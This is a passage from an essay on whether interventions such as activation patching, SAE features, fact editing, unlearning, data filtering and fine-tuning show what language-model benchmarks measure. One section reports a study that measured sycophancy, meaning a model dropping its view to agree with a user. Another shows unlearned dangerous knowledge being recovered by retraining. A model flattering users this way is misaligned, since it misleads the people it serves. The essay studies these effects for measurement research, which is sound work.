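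It's hard to know how far this applies to language models, which have to use their weights for many tasks. XOR is also an extreme case because it has only four combinations of inputs, apart from a little noise added in training, so there are few ways to tell competing explanations apart. But size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers.

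All 85 circuits compute XOR, so the surplus doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to know whether the network has that ability. It does matter when the attribute is a particular way of reaching the answer. If "calculates the sum" and "looks up the sum" both fitted the same interventions, a test would measure calculation under the first explanation but not under the second.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

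Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. In an interchange intervention, an alignment map collects each variable of the algorithm in its own block of the activations. Most researchers use linear maps, which can only do things like rotate the activations. The theory of causal abstraction does not require this, and if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly under five assumptions:

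- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activation in that layer leads to that output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network already gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map recover the entire input from the activations. The third lets it produce activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm would give after a swap. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

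In practice they often could. The maps were small reversible neural networks, tested on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was again to complete sentences about two people, and the algorithm's intermediate variable recorded the order in which the names recurred. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet the maps achieved a perfect match with the algorithm in untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random.

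An untrained model can't do the task, so the match is not evidence of how the model does it. The theorem assumes right answers, so it doesn't cover untrained models, and the problem is wider in practice than the theorem implies. In another experiment, a small network was given two pairs of items and had to classify whether the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Even before training, the network agreed with one algorithm on over 80% of interventions.

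Every kind of map failed for one algorithm, which does the same task but first copies one of the inputs. Agreement stayed around 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, since the network seemed to retain the input. So researchers may be unable to train a map that finds a match, even when one exists in principle.

### Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning?

A researcher can also find a real feature and give it the wrong name. Many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. They then check which texts activate each feature. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), for example, calls directions found with an SAE "reasoning vectors".

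Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such labels in six models. They compared ordinary web text with worked solutions, including 1,000 solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and cut both into 64-token pieces. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activations best distinguished the solutions from the web text. This is the usual way to find reasoning features, but words such as "wait" and "let" are also more common in solutions than in web text.

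Ma and colleagues therefore inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into the web text, without adding any reasoning. They tried several insertion methods and counted the largest effect. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. The 90% figure includes quite small effects, which are easier to find when only the largest of several results is counted. In their main models, between 23% and 66% of features showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations).

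They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, Gemini proposed an explanation, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased solutions so that they should not activate it. It had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

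This test is demanding, since a determined search might find counterexamples to almost any label. It would help to run the same procedure on a feature with a less disputed meaning, such as one for French text, and see whether it passed. The paraphrase results also depend on how well Gemini judged whether the reasoning was unchanged. The word insertions don't, and they are enough to show that the usual selection method often selects features that respond to vocabulary.

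A plausible reason for this is that SAEs learn under a penalty that discourages them from using many features at once. Suppose an activation contains a cue of strength 1, perhaps the word "wait", and signs of reasoning with the same total strength but spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 in each. If the penalty subtracts 0.3 from every value and sets anything smaller to zero, the cue survives at 0.7 and nearly all the signs of reasoning disappear. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised SAE. This effect also means that their results aren't evidence against reasoning that is spread over many features.

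They also tried steering with three of the features, and describe the effects as minimal. However, steering with one of these features lowered a model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. The questions have four options, so the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The steering probably disrupted its answers in some general way, and the drop is not evidence that the feature represents reasoning.

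### Coin tosses and other perfect fits

Psychometricians already knew that a model could fit without the attribute behind it. In the Rasch model, a person with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

The coin tosses that Borsboom and colleagues mentioned in 2003 fit this model as the special case in which θ equals b for every person and coin, so P is always .5. A researcher could notice the problem because the estimated ability would not really vary. People who got many heads with one half of the coins would be no more likely than anyone else to get many with the other half.

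Borsboom and colleagues also cite a result by Suppes and Zanotti, which implies that for any three right-or-wrong items answered by the same people, some latent variable can account for the answers. The latent variable can be the pattern of answers itself, such as right, wrong, right. Among people with the same pattern, one answer doesn't help predict another, so local independence holds. But this variable explains nothing, because it only restates the data. An unrestricted alignment map succeeds in a similar way, by keeping enough information about the input to work out every answer.

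They concluded that giving a latent variable a theoretical meaning requires an inference beyond the data and the mathematics. Calling an SAE feature "reasoning" because it is more active in worked solutions also requires such an inference.

### How much do the remedies restore?

The most obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter's theorem does not apply to them, and in the largest Pythia model the accuracy of the match rose with the model's own performance during training. Researchers could also run the same search on an untrained copy of the model and reject any kind of map that succeeds there. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled reason to prefer linear maps in general, since a model may represent some things in a non-linear way. Simple maps can also mislead, as the linear direction in GPT-2 did, and they do not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues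 found 159 matches even when they assigned variables directly to groups of neurons, without rotating anything.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, help show when two maps amount to the same explanation. Once each concept has its own block of numbers, any reversible change within the blocks preserves the explanation, as does moving the numbers to new positions. A change that mixes blocks breaks at least one possible explanation. Suppose there are two variables, each 0 or 1, and someone replaces the first with the XOR of both. Setting the original first variable to 0 now means copying the second variable into the first position, so the intervention no longer sets a variable to one fixed value. The theorem takes the blocks as given, so it can't be used to check whether researchers chose the right ones.

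A second remedy is to require predictions about new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to an old one in philosophy. If a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects their states, then far too many systems implement far too many computations. Geiger and colleagues think the question of which mappings to allow is best approached through generalisation and prediction.

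Testing on new inputs works well against maps that have memorised their examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the match was poor. Such testing works less well against dormant routes, since the misleading direction in GPT-2 affected new sentences too. It can distinguish lookup from calculation if the new inputs include unfamiliar sums, but it can't distinguish two algorithms that give the same answer to every question, such as the two for XOR.

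Agreement between methods gives the best protection against a dormant route. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find their direction in the running total. They then calculated a second direction from the weights of the attention heads that use the information about name order, choosing the one that would most shift those heads' attention from one name to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for a typical pair of random directions. They also confirmed that the heads thought to supply this information write to the direction they had found. The methods weren't fully independent, because both relied on the same earlier analysis of where to look, but they could easily have disagreed.

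Researchers validating a test wouldn't need to narrow the explanations down to one if all those that remained implied that the same attribute produces the differences in scores. Physicists likewise have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities and make the same predictions. To show that a test measures reasoning, researchers would at least have to rule out every explanation in which the model recalls the answer or responds to familiar wording. To use Makelov's second method, they would also need to know which later components depend on the result of a reasoning step, as researchers did for the order of two names.

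## Do editing and unlearning remove knowledge or only correct answers?

Knowledge is easier than reasoning to test by intervention, because people can largely agree on what losing knowledge would mean. If a benchmark measures knowledge of astronomy, removing that knowledge from a model should lower the model's score. Scores should also fall on other tests of the same knowledge, including tests in another format and questions whose answers follow from astronomical facts. Scores on unrelated tests, such as grammar or history, should stay about the same.

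A lower benchmark score alone is weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge, because the model can stop giving right answers and still have the knowledge. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the knowledge is gone. They have tried editing single facts, making models unlearn whole subjects, and keeping a subject out of the training data.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations one at a time. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage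 points, and restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP layers accounted for most of the effect at that position.

Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in one of these MLP layers as a lookup table. The subject's name produces a vector k, the key, and multiplying W by k gives a vector that carries facts about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for a vector v that would make the model answer "Paris", then changed the matrix to

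W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk]

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps keep the change from disturbing other facts. When the model multiplies W′ by k, the added term equals v − Wk, so the result is exactly v.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. After practically every edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so on 96.4% of paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects, where nothing should have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. But the edits worked in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" didn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needed a separate edit.

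Edits worked best in the middle layers that tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there, but they compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing effects with edit success for each of 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

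A ceiling effect may account for part of this result. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

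They suggest that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit shows that researchers can write "Paris" into a layer, but it doesn't show that the model read "Seattle" from that layer before the edit. The location in itself matters little for a benchmark, which can measure knowledge wherever the model stores it. But if an edit only overrides a fact, the model may still contain that fact.

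*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) provides evidence that editing leaves the original facts in the model. The paper describes a mask that targets a small share of a model's weights and was trained on a small set of edits. Applying the mask also recovered the original facts behind edits it was not trained on. The mask could not have supplied those facts, so the edited models must still have had them. The paper attributes the edits' effect to excessive attention, which keeps the original fact from reaching the output.

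### Does an edit reach the facts it implies?

If Lionel Messi joins a team in another country, the league he plays in changes, and probably his country of residence too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, 2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates related facts like these. They counted only edits that had worked, and asked only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit.

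Average accuracy after editing ranged from 38% to 66% across models and editing methods. The edited models did well when a question only used another name for the same subject, answering at least 86.8% correctly in every setting. They did much worse on questions about an edit's logical consequences. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model answered 53.8% of these questions correctly for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Popular subjects are connected to more facts, so editing a fact about one has more consequences.

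Poor reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. A 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA scored on average more than 29 points higher this way than after ROME edits. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt.

Edits left old knowledge in place but also had other effects. Among 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after ROME edits, it gave the original answer to only 20.5%, declined to answer 45% with words like "unknown", and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer to the other 34.5%. In the terms used for interventions in psychology, the edits were fat-handed, meaning that they affected more than their target. The models were small by current standards, and ROME did better on larger ones.

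ROME may change an answer without changing the knowledge behind it. Or a model of this kind may have no single piece of knowledge about where Messi plays, only many separate associations, one of which ROME changed. Either way, we would learn little about a benchmark from the edit, because the researchers chose the new answer to the edited question, and the answers to related questions change in ways that nobody intended.

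### Separating hidden knowledge from new learning

Unlearning methods are meant to remove many facts at once. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) examines three of them, mainly in Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference trains a model to do worse on the unwanted facts but still do well on other text. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the activations in some layers when a prompt concerns the unwanted subject. The third method trains the model on wrong answers.

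They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the model's weights, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from chance variation in training.

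Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger used an indirect test. They divided the unwanted facts into two sets, T and V, and made the model unlearn both. Then they fine-tuned it on T and tested it on V. In most experiments, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

Earlier studies retrained models on the same facts they later tested, and measured how quickly the scores recovered. As with retraining after ablation, this couldn't show whether the facts had survived or the model had learned them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using facts that are independent of one another. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help anyone work out the year of another, so training on T can't teach the facts in V, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold answers. If the model then gets V right, those facts must still have been in its weights.

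Two controls support this reasoning. In the first, Deeb and Roger made up a list of names with random years of birth. A model not previously trained on the list reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In the second, they taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers until it got 98% right, then trained only the second half to suppress some of them. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%, so the test detected hidden knowledge that was certainly present.

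Retraining recovered most of the knowledge of facts that Llama had learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The rate was at least 88% for all three methods, as long as unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. It slightly overstates recovery because it doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the rate would be 88%, but it would be 83% after subtracting 25 points for guessing from both scores.

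The made-up birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, were easier to remove. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but for the other two methods it was below 35%, which is close to chance. Experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them can therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) similarly reports that models that handle images as well as text forgot pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge.

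Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not bring back V even though V was still there. Their test also doesn't work for skills such as coding and reasoning, because researchers would have to divide each skill into two parts such that practice in one doesn't help with the other.

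### What unlearning removed in studies from 2026

Much of the work from 2026 also finds that unlearned models keep knowledge they no longer show. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares unlearned models with a model retrained without the unwanted facts. Many matched the retrained model on the phrasings used in training, but showed that they still had the facts when tested on held-out paraphrases. Among models unlearned by methods that train against particular phrasings, 77% to 87% failed this test. Methods that altered the weights directly suppressed the facts across phrasings, but also damaged knowledge the models were supposed to keep.

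Indirect questions also reveal retained knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tried to recover unlearned facts with direct questions and with questions that require several steps, and the multi-step questions often recovered more. Similarly, edits changed the answer to the direct question but often failed to change the answers that follow from it. In both cases, the intervention mainly affected the questions closest to those used to carry it out.

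Suppressing an output may require only a small change to a network. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) trains small networks to stop reporting one feature of their input while still reporting the others. In some of the networks, restoring a single number, the bias on that feature's output, was enough to recover the feature. Language models are far more complicated, but this example shows how an output can disappear while the information behind it remains.

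Suppression and removal may also be stages of one process. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moves step by step from a model's original weights θ₀ to its unlearned weights θᵤ:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ

As t rose from 0 to 1, the models stopped reproducing the unwanted text before they showed deeper signs of forgetting. An experimenter who stopped as soon as the benchmark score dropped might therefore have changed only the model's answers.

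Some newer methods do better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test to compare models whose accuracy was nearly identical after unlearning. Those trained with the new method recovered less when retrained on T. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), the unwanted knowledge did not resurface when researchers retrained models on material the models were meant to keep. This is encouraging, though this retraining helps a model recover hidden facts less than retraining on T does.

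A score that recovers after retraining does not always show that the knowledge survived unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that unlearning had damaged so badly that it did poorly on everything. Retraining raised its score on the unwanted subject, but apparently by repairing the model in general. Researchers can detect this by checking whether scores on other subjects rise by a similar amount.

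Tests for damage to other knowledge are most revealing when they cover topics close to the target. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extends WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge with dangerous uses, by adding harmless questions close in meaning to the unlearned material. In the astronomy example, a model that had also lost its knowledge of optics would pass a check on history and grammar, but its lower astronomy score would be hard to interpret.

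Finally, researchers can remove the wrong thing. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates removing a concept from removing the influence of particular training examples. Suppose an intervention cancelled the effect of a hundred articles about Jupiter on a model that was also trained on a thousand others containing the same facts. The model's score would stay the same, but that wouldn't be evidence against the benchmark, because the model would still know as much about Jupiter. *Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that outsiders usually can't see what a model has memorised, so their list of facts to remove may omit some that it knows and include others that it never learned.

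### Models that never read about the subject

Knowledge that a model never learned can't remain hidden inside it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text filtered to remove a potentially dangerous area of biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. A strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a classifier to let harmless documents back in.

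O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 questions with four options each. To find questions that a model could answer without the relevant knowledge, they gave three other models the options without the questions. These models still chose the right option between 50% and 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, which O'Brien and colleagues called shortcut questions. They called the other 868 robust. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

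| Questions | Unfiltered model | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| Shortcut | 73.3 | 56.8 | 49.1 |
| Robust | 43.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |

Always choosing the longest option would get 46% of all the questions right. This rule requires no knowledge of biology, yet it scores higher than both filtered models and comes within seven points of the unfiltered one. The filtered models got about half of the shortcut questions right without having been trained on the documents that teach the subject. Their overall scores were around 40%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that the models knew a fair amount of biology.

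Knowledge still helps models answer the shortcut questions, though. Filtering lowered scores on them by 16.5 or 24.2 points, compared with about 9 points on the robust questions. One possible reason is that a well-informed model can sometimes recognise the right option without seeing the question. If only one of four statements about capital cities is true, a model that knows geography can choose it without knowing what was asked. The three models used to identify the shortcut questions had not been through this filter, so some of their successful guesses may have relied on knowledge of biology.

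To estimate how much of the benchmark score depended on the missing documents, we can compare the points lost with the points above chance:

(52.8 − 41.2) / (52.8 − 25) = 0.42

With the strong filter, the figure is 0.46, so less than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing depended on those documents. The rest could come from shortcuts, general biology, or relevant text that the filter missed.

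Changing the format made the test a purer measure of the knowledge. For 1,076 of the questions, O'Brien and colleagues left the options out of the prompt and had the model assign a probability to each answer separately, so it could no longer compare them. The unfiltered model scored 36.3%, and the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. Nearly all of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing therefore depended on the documents that filtering removed. But that advantage was only about 11 points, so the test would need many questions to distinguish models whose knowledge differs slightly.

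O'Brien and colleagues also checked other explanations for the lower scores. The filter might have removed practice with multiple-choice questions, so they fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 documents in that format. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points. Filtering also had not made the model worse in general. The weakly filtered model scored one point lower than the unfiltered one on MMLU (44.7% against 45.7%) and slightly higher on HellaSwag, on a test of physical common sense, and on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

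The most informative check was an open-book test, in which the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, so they could still read about the subject and understand the questions. Models that had undergone circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text, often failed even when the passage was in the prompt. Circuit breaking had therefore impaired their use of information about the subject, whether or not it had removed any. Its effect also wore off quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia text, which could hardly have taught them the biology. The filtered models' scores didn't change after the same fine-tuning.

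These experiments come closest to confirming the prediction about knowledge benchmarks. Models without the knowledge did worse on the benchmark and in another format, but about as well as before on unrelated tests. On the causal account, this is good evidence that the biology part of WMDP is a valid test of that knowledge, and equally good evidence that a large part of the score measures something else.

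### Editing, unlearning and filtering as tests of validity

| Manipulation | What researchers compare | What happens to the knowledge | Main rival explanation for a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | One model before and after a change to a fact | The old fact often remains | Disturbance of related facts |
| Unlearning | One model before and after training against a subject | Much of it usually remains | Suppressed answers or general damage |
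| Filtering | Two models with different training data | The model learns little of it | Loss of other useful text |

Filtering can also support a different causal claim from the other two methods. Unlearning alters an existing model, whereas filtering produces a separate model that has less knowledge because some text was removed from its training data. Differences in training data are also one of the usual reasons that models from different companies differ. Comparing filtered and unfiltered models therefore gives more direct evidence about whether a model with a higher score has more knowledge. However, two training runs can also differ by chance, and O'Brien and colleagues trained only one model with each filter. Their pretraining runs cost up to $476,000 in total, so few researchers could repeat them several times.

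Fine-tuning on the missing subject also tests whether filtering and unlearning do different things. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) fine-tunes both kinds of model on medical text. Errors fell steeply almost at once in the models unlearned with RMU, but gradually in the filtered models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the individual medical tokens needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model to match an ordinary model's performance. This is what we would expect if the RMU model was recovering medical knowledge and the filtered model was learning it.

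*DETER* (2026) points out that filtering controls only what a model reads, not what it learns, and adds a step that suppresses learning about the subject during pretraining. The resulting models were substantially harder to teach the subject afterwards than models with filtering alone. This may be because filtered models learn some of the subject from the remaining text, or because the extra step itself makes later learning harder.

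Researchers could also use filtered models to improve a benchmark. They could train several, give them each question in various wordings, and replace the questions that the models consistently get right. Unlearned models are less suitable, because a right answer might come from knowledge that unlearning failed to remove.

None of this transfers easily to reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which require only a certain style of response. Reasoning isn't a style, but it appears in documents on many subjects, including proofs, court judgments, repair manuals and detective stories. A developer who removed them all would also remove much of the text from which a model learns to read.

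## When fine-tuning raises a score, has the attribute changed?

Keeping reasoning out of a model's training data may be impractical, but developers routinely try to add reasoning ability by fine-tuning models on mathematics and code. Scores on reasoning benchmarks usually rise afterwards. If they rose because the training improved the model's reasoning, this would be evidence that the benchmarks are valid. But training can also raise a score by teaching a model to answer in the expected format.

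### What a real gain should look like

Researchers can tell these cases apart as they did in the schooling studies, by checking whether the gains follow the loadings. Suppose training raises the attribute η by Δη, and also raises the score on test j by sⱼ for reasons peculiar to that test. The expected gain is

Δxⱼ = λⱼΔη + sⱼ

In this invented example, the loadings are in points per unit of η:

| Test | Loading | Gain from general training | Gain from narrow training | Gain from mixed training |
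|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 10 | 10 | 15 | 14 |
| Logic puzzles | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Planning | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Spelling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The general training raised η by one unit. The narrow training didn't change η, although it produced the largest gain on word problems. The mixed training raised η by half a unit, which accounts for 5 of the 14 points it gained on word problems. The other 9 came from something specific to that test.

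Real gains are harder to interpret. A model that already scores 95% on a test can gain only five more points, whatever the test's loading. If all the reasoning tests are multiple-choice, a model that gets better at choosing options will improve on all of them, so researchers again need tests in several formats, plus a control test, such as spelling, in one of those formats.

### Training on the test task

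Developers can prepare a model for a type of test without showing it any of the test's questions, for instance by adding other multiple-choice questions to its training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured the effect of such preparation on scores by comparing base models trained before and after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention these practices. The 56 models had 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored on average 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K.

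They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained much more, and the gap on each benchmark shrank to about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. They also created such a gap deliberately by fine-tuning only the older models, whose fine-tuned copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K.

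Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues helped explain the newer models' lead on MMLU by changing the format of benchmark questions. ARC and HellaSwag normally use a cloze format, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, in which the model never sees the options side by side. Older and newer models did about equally well in this format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple-choice, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Converting MMLU to the cloze format reduced the newer models' lead from about seven points to less than one. Because the lead depended on the format, leaked questions are a poor explanation for it. The newer models were mostly better at multiple choice, and didn't necessarily know more.

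MMLU could still be a valid test of knowledge on the causal account, because differences in knowledge may well explain why models trained with more computation score higher. But they don't explain much of the difference in scores between the two generations.

The GSM8K result is more ambiguous. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat fine-tuning as an intervention, do(T = t), that sets the amount of training on the test task, T, to the same value for every model. But training on 600,000 worked problems could teach a model mathematics as well as make it familiar with the task. Perhaps the newer models really were better at reasoning about word problems because they had seen such material earlier, and the older models caught up by learning the same thing. The experiment is good evidence that preparation caused the gap, but it doesn't show whether preparation improved the models' mathematical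 ability or only their familiarity with the task.

The gap also did not close on every benchmark. It fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data was less relevant to these tests. For example, most of the multiple-choice questions in that data had four options, while those in MMLU Pro have ten.

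### What equal preparation does to the general factor

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, which produced 1,464 altered models. After fine-tuning, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after. The first principal component's share of the variance in scores rose from 70% to 86%.

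We would expect this if unequal preparation had been adding a different sⱼ to each model's score on each test, and equal preparation removed most of these differences. But it isn't strong evidence of a general reasoning attribute. The first component rises with the computation used in pretraining, so it may be a proxy for scale, like the dominant factor that Kearns found.

Zhang and colleagues say that their method measures a model's "potential". In base models, they could largely predict the ranking after fine-tuning from how well each model predicted ordinary text beforehand (τ = 0.78), so the potential was probably there before fine-tuning. But potential is different from ability, since someone who would speak good French after a month's course does not speak it yet. A test given after fine-tuning may partly measure how easily a model learns.

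### When a questionnaire moves by itself

A manipulation can change a score a lot without changing the behaviour the score is supposed to reflect. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found this with personality questionnaires in *The Personality Illusion*. They changed the prompt instead of the weights, telling 12 chat models to act as an agreeable character or as one with strong self-regulation, and then gave the models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and on self-regulation.

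The behavioural test for agreeableness measured sycophancy. A model answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after seeing a user's opposing opinion, and switching to the user's view counted as sycophantic. The test for self-regulation was a game in which the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after it was told that some would earn points and others would lose them.

The researchers checked how well each score predicted whether a model had received the persona. A coefficient of β means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of this by e^β.

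| Persona | β for the matching questionnaire score | β for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

The ranges cover three ways of writing the prompt. A higher agreeableness score multiplied the odds by at least 37, and a higher sycophancy score by at most 1.4. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the questionnaire analysis used all six trait scores together and the behavioural analysis used one at a time. This is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

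If agreeableness is a disposition to act in certain ways, the persona seems to have changed how the models described themselves without changing the disposition. The questionnaire would then measure something like self-description. But this conclusion holds only if sycophancy is a good measure of agreeableness. In people the two are related, but an agreeable person can politely stick to an opinion about a moral dilemma.

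Without these personas, the questionnaires also predicted behaviour poorly across five tasks. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of associations went in that direction, so the mismatch may not hold for all models.

Fine-tuning can shift scores on these questionnaires too. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared six base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less. Given the persona results, we can't conclude from this alone that the training changed how the models would behave.

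### Does training on mathematics improve other reasoning?

With reasoning, researchers can at least train a model on one subject and test it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. They trained one by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other two learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, one with long reasoning and one without. The table gives the percentage scores on seven of the twelve tests.

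| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
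| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

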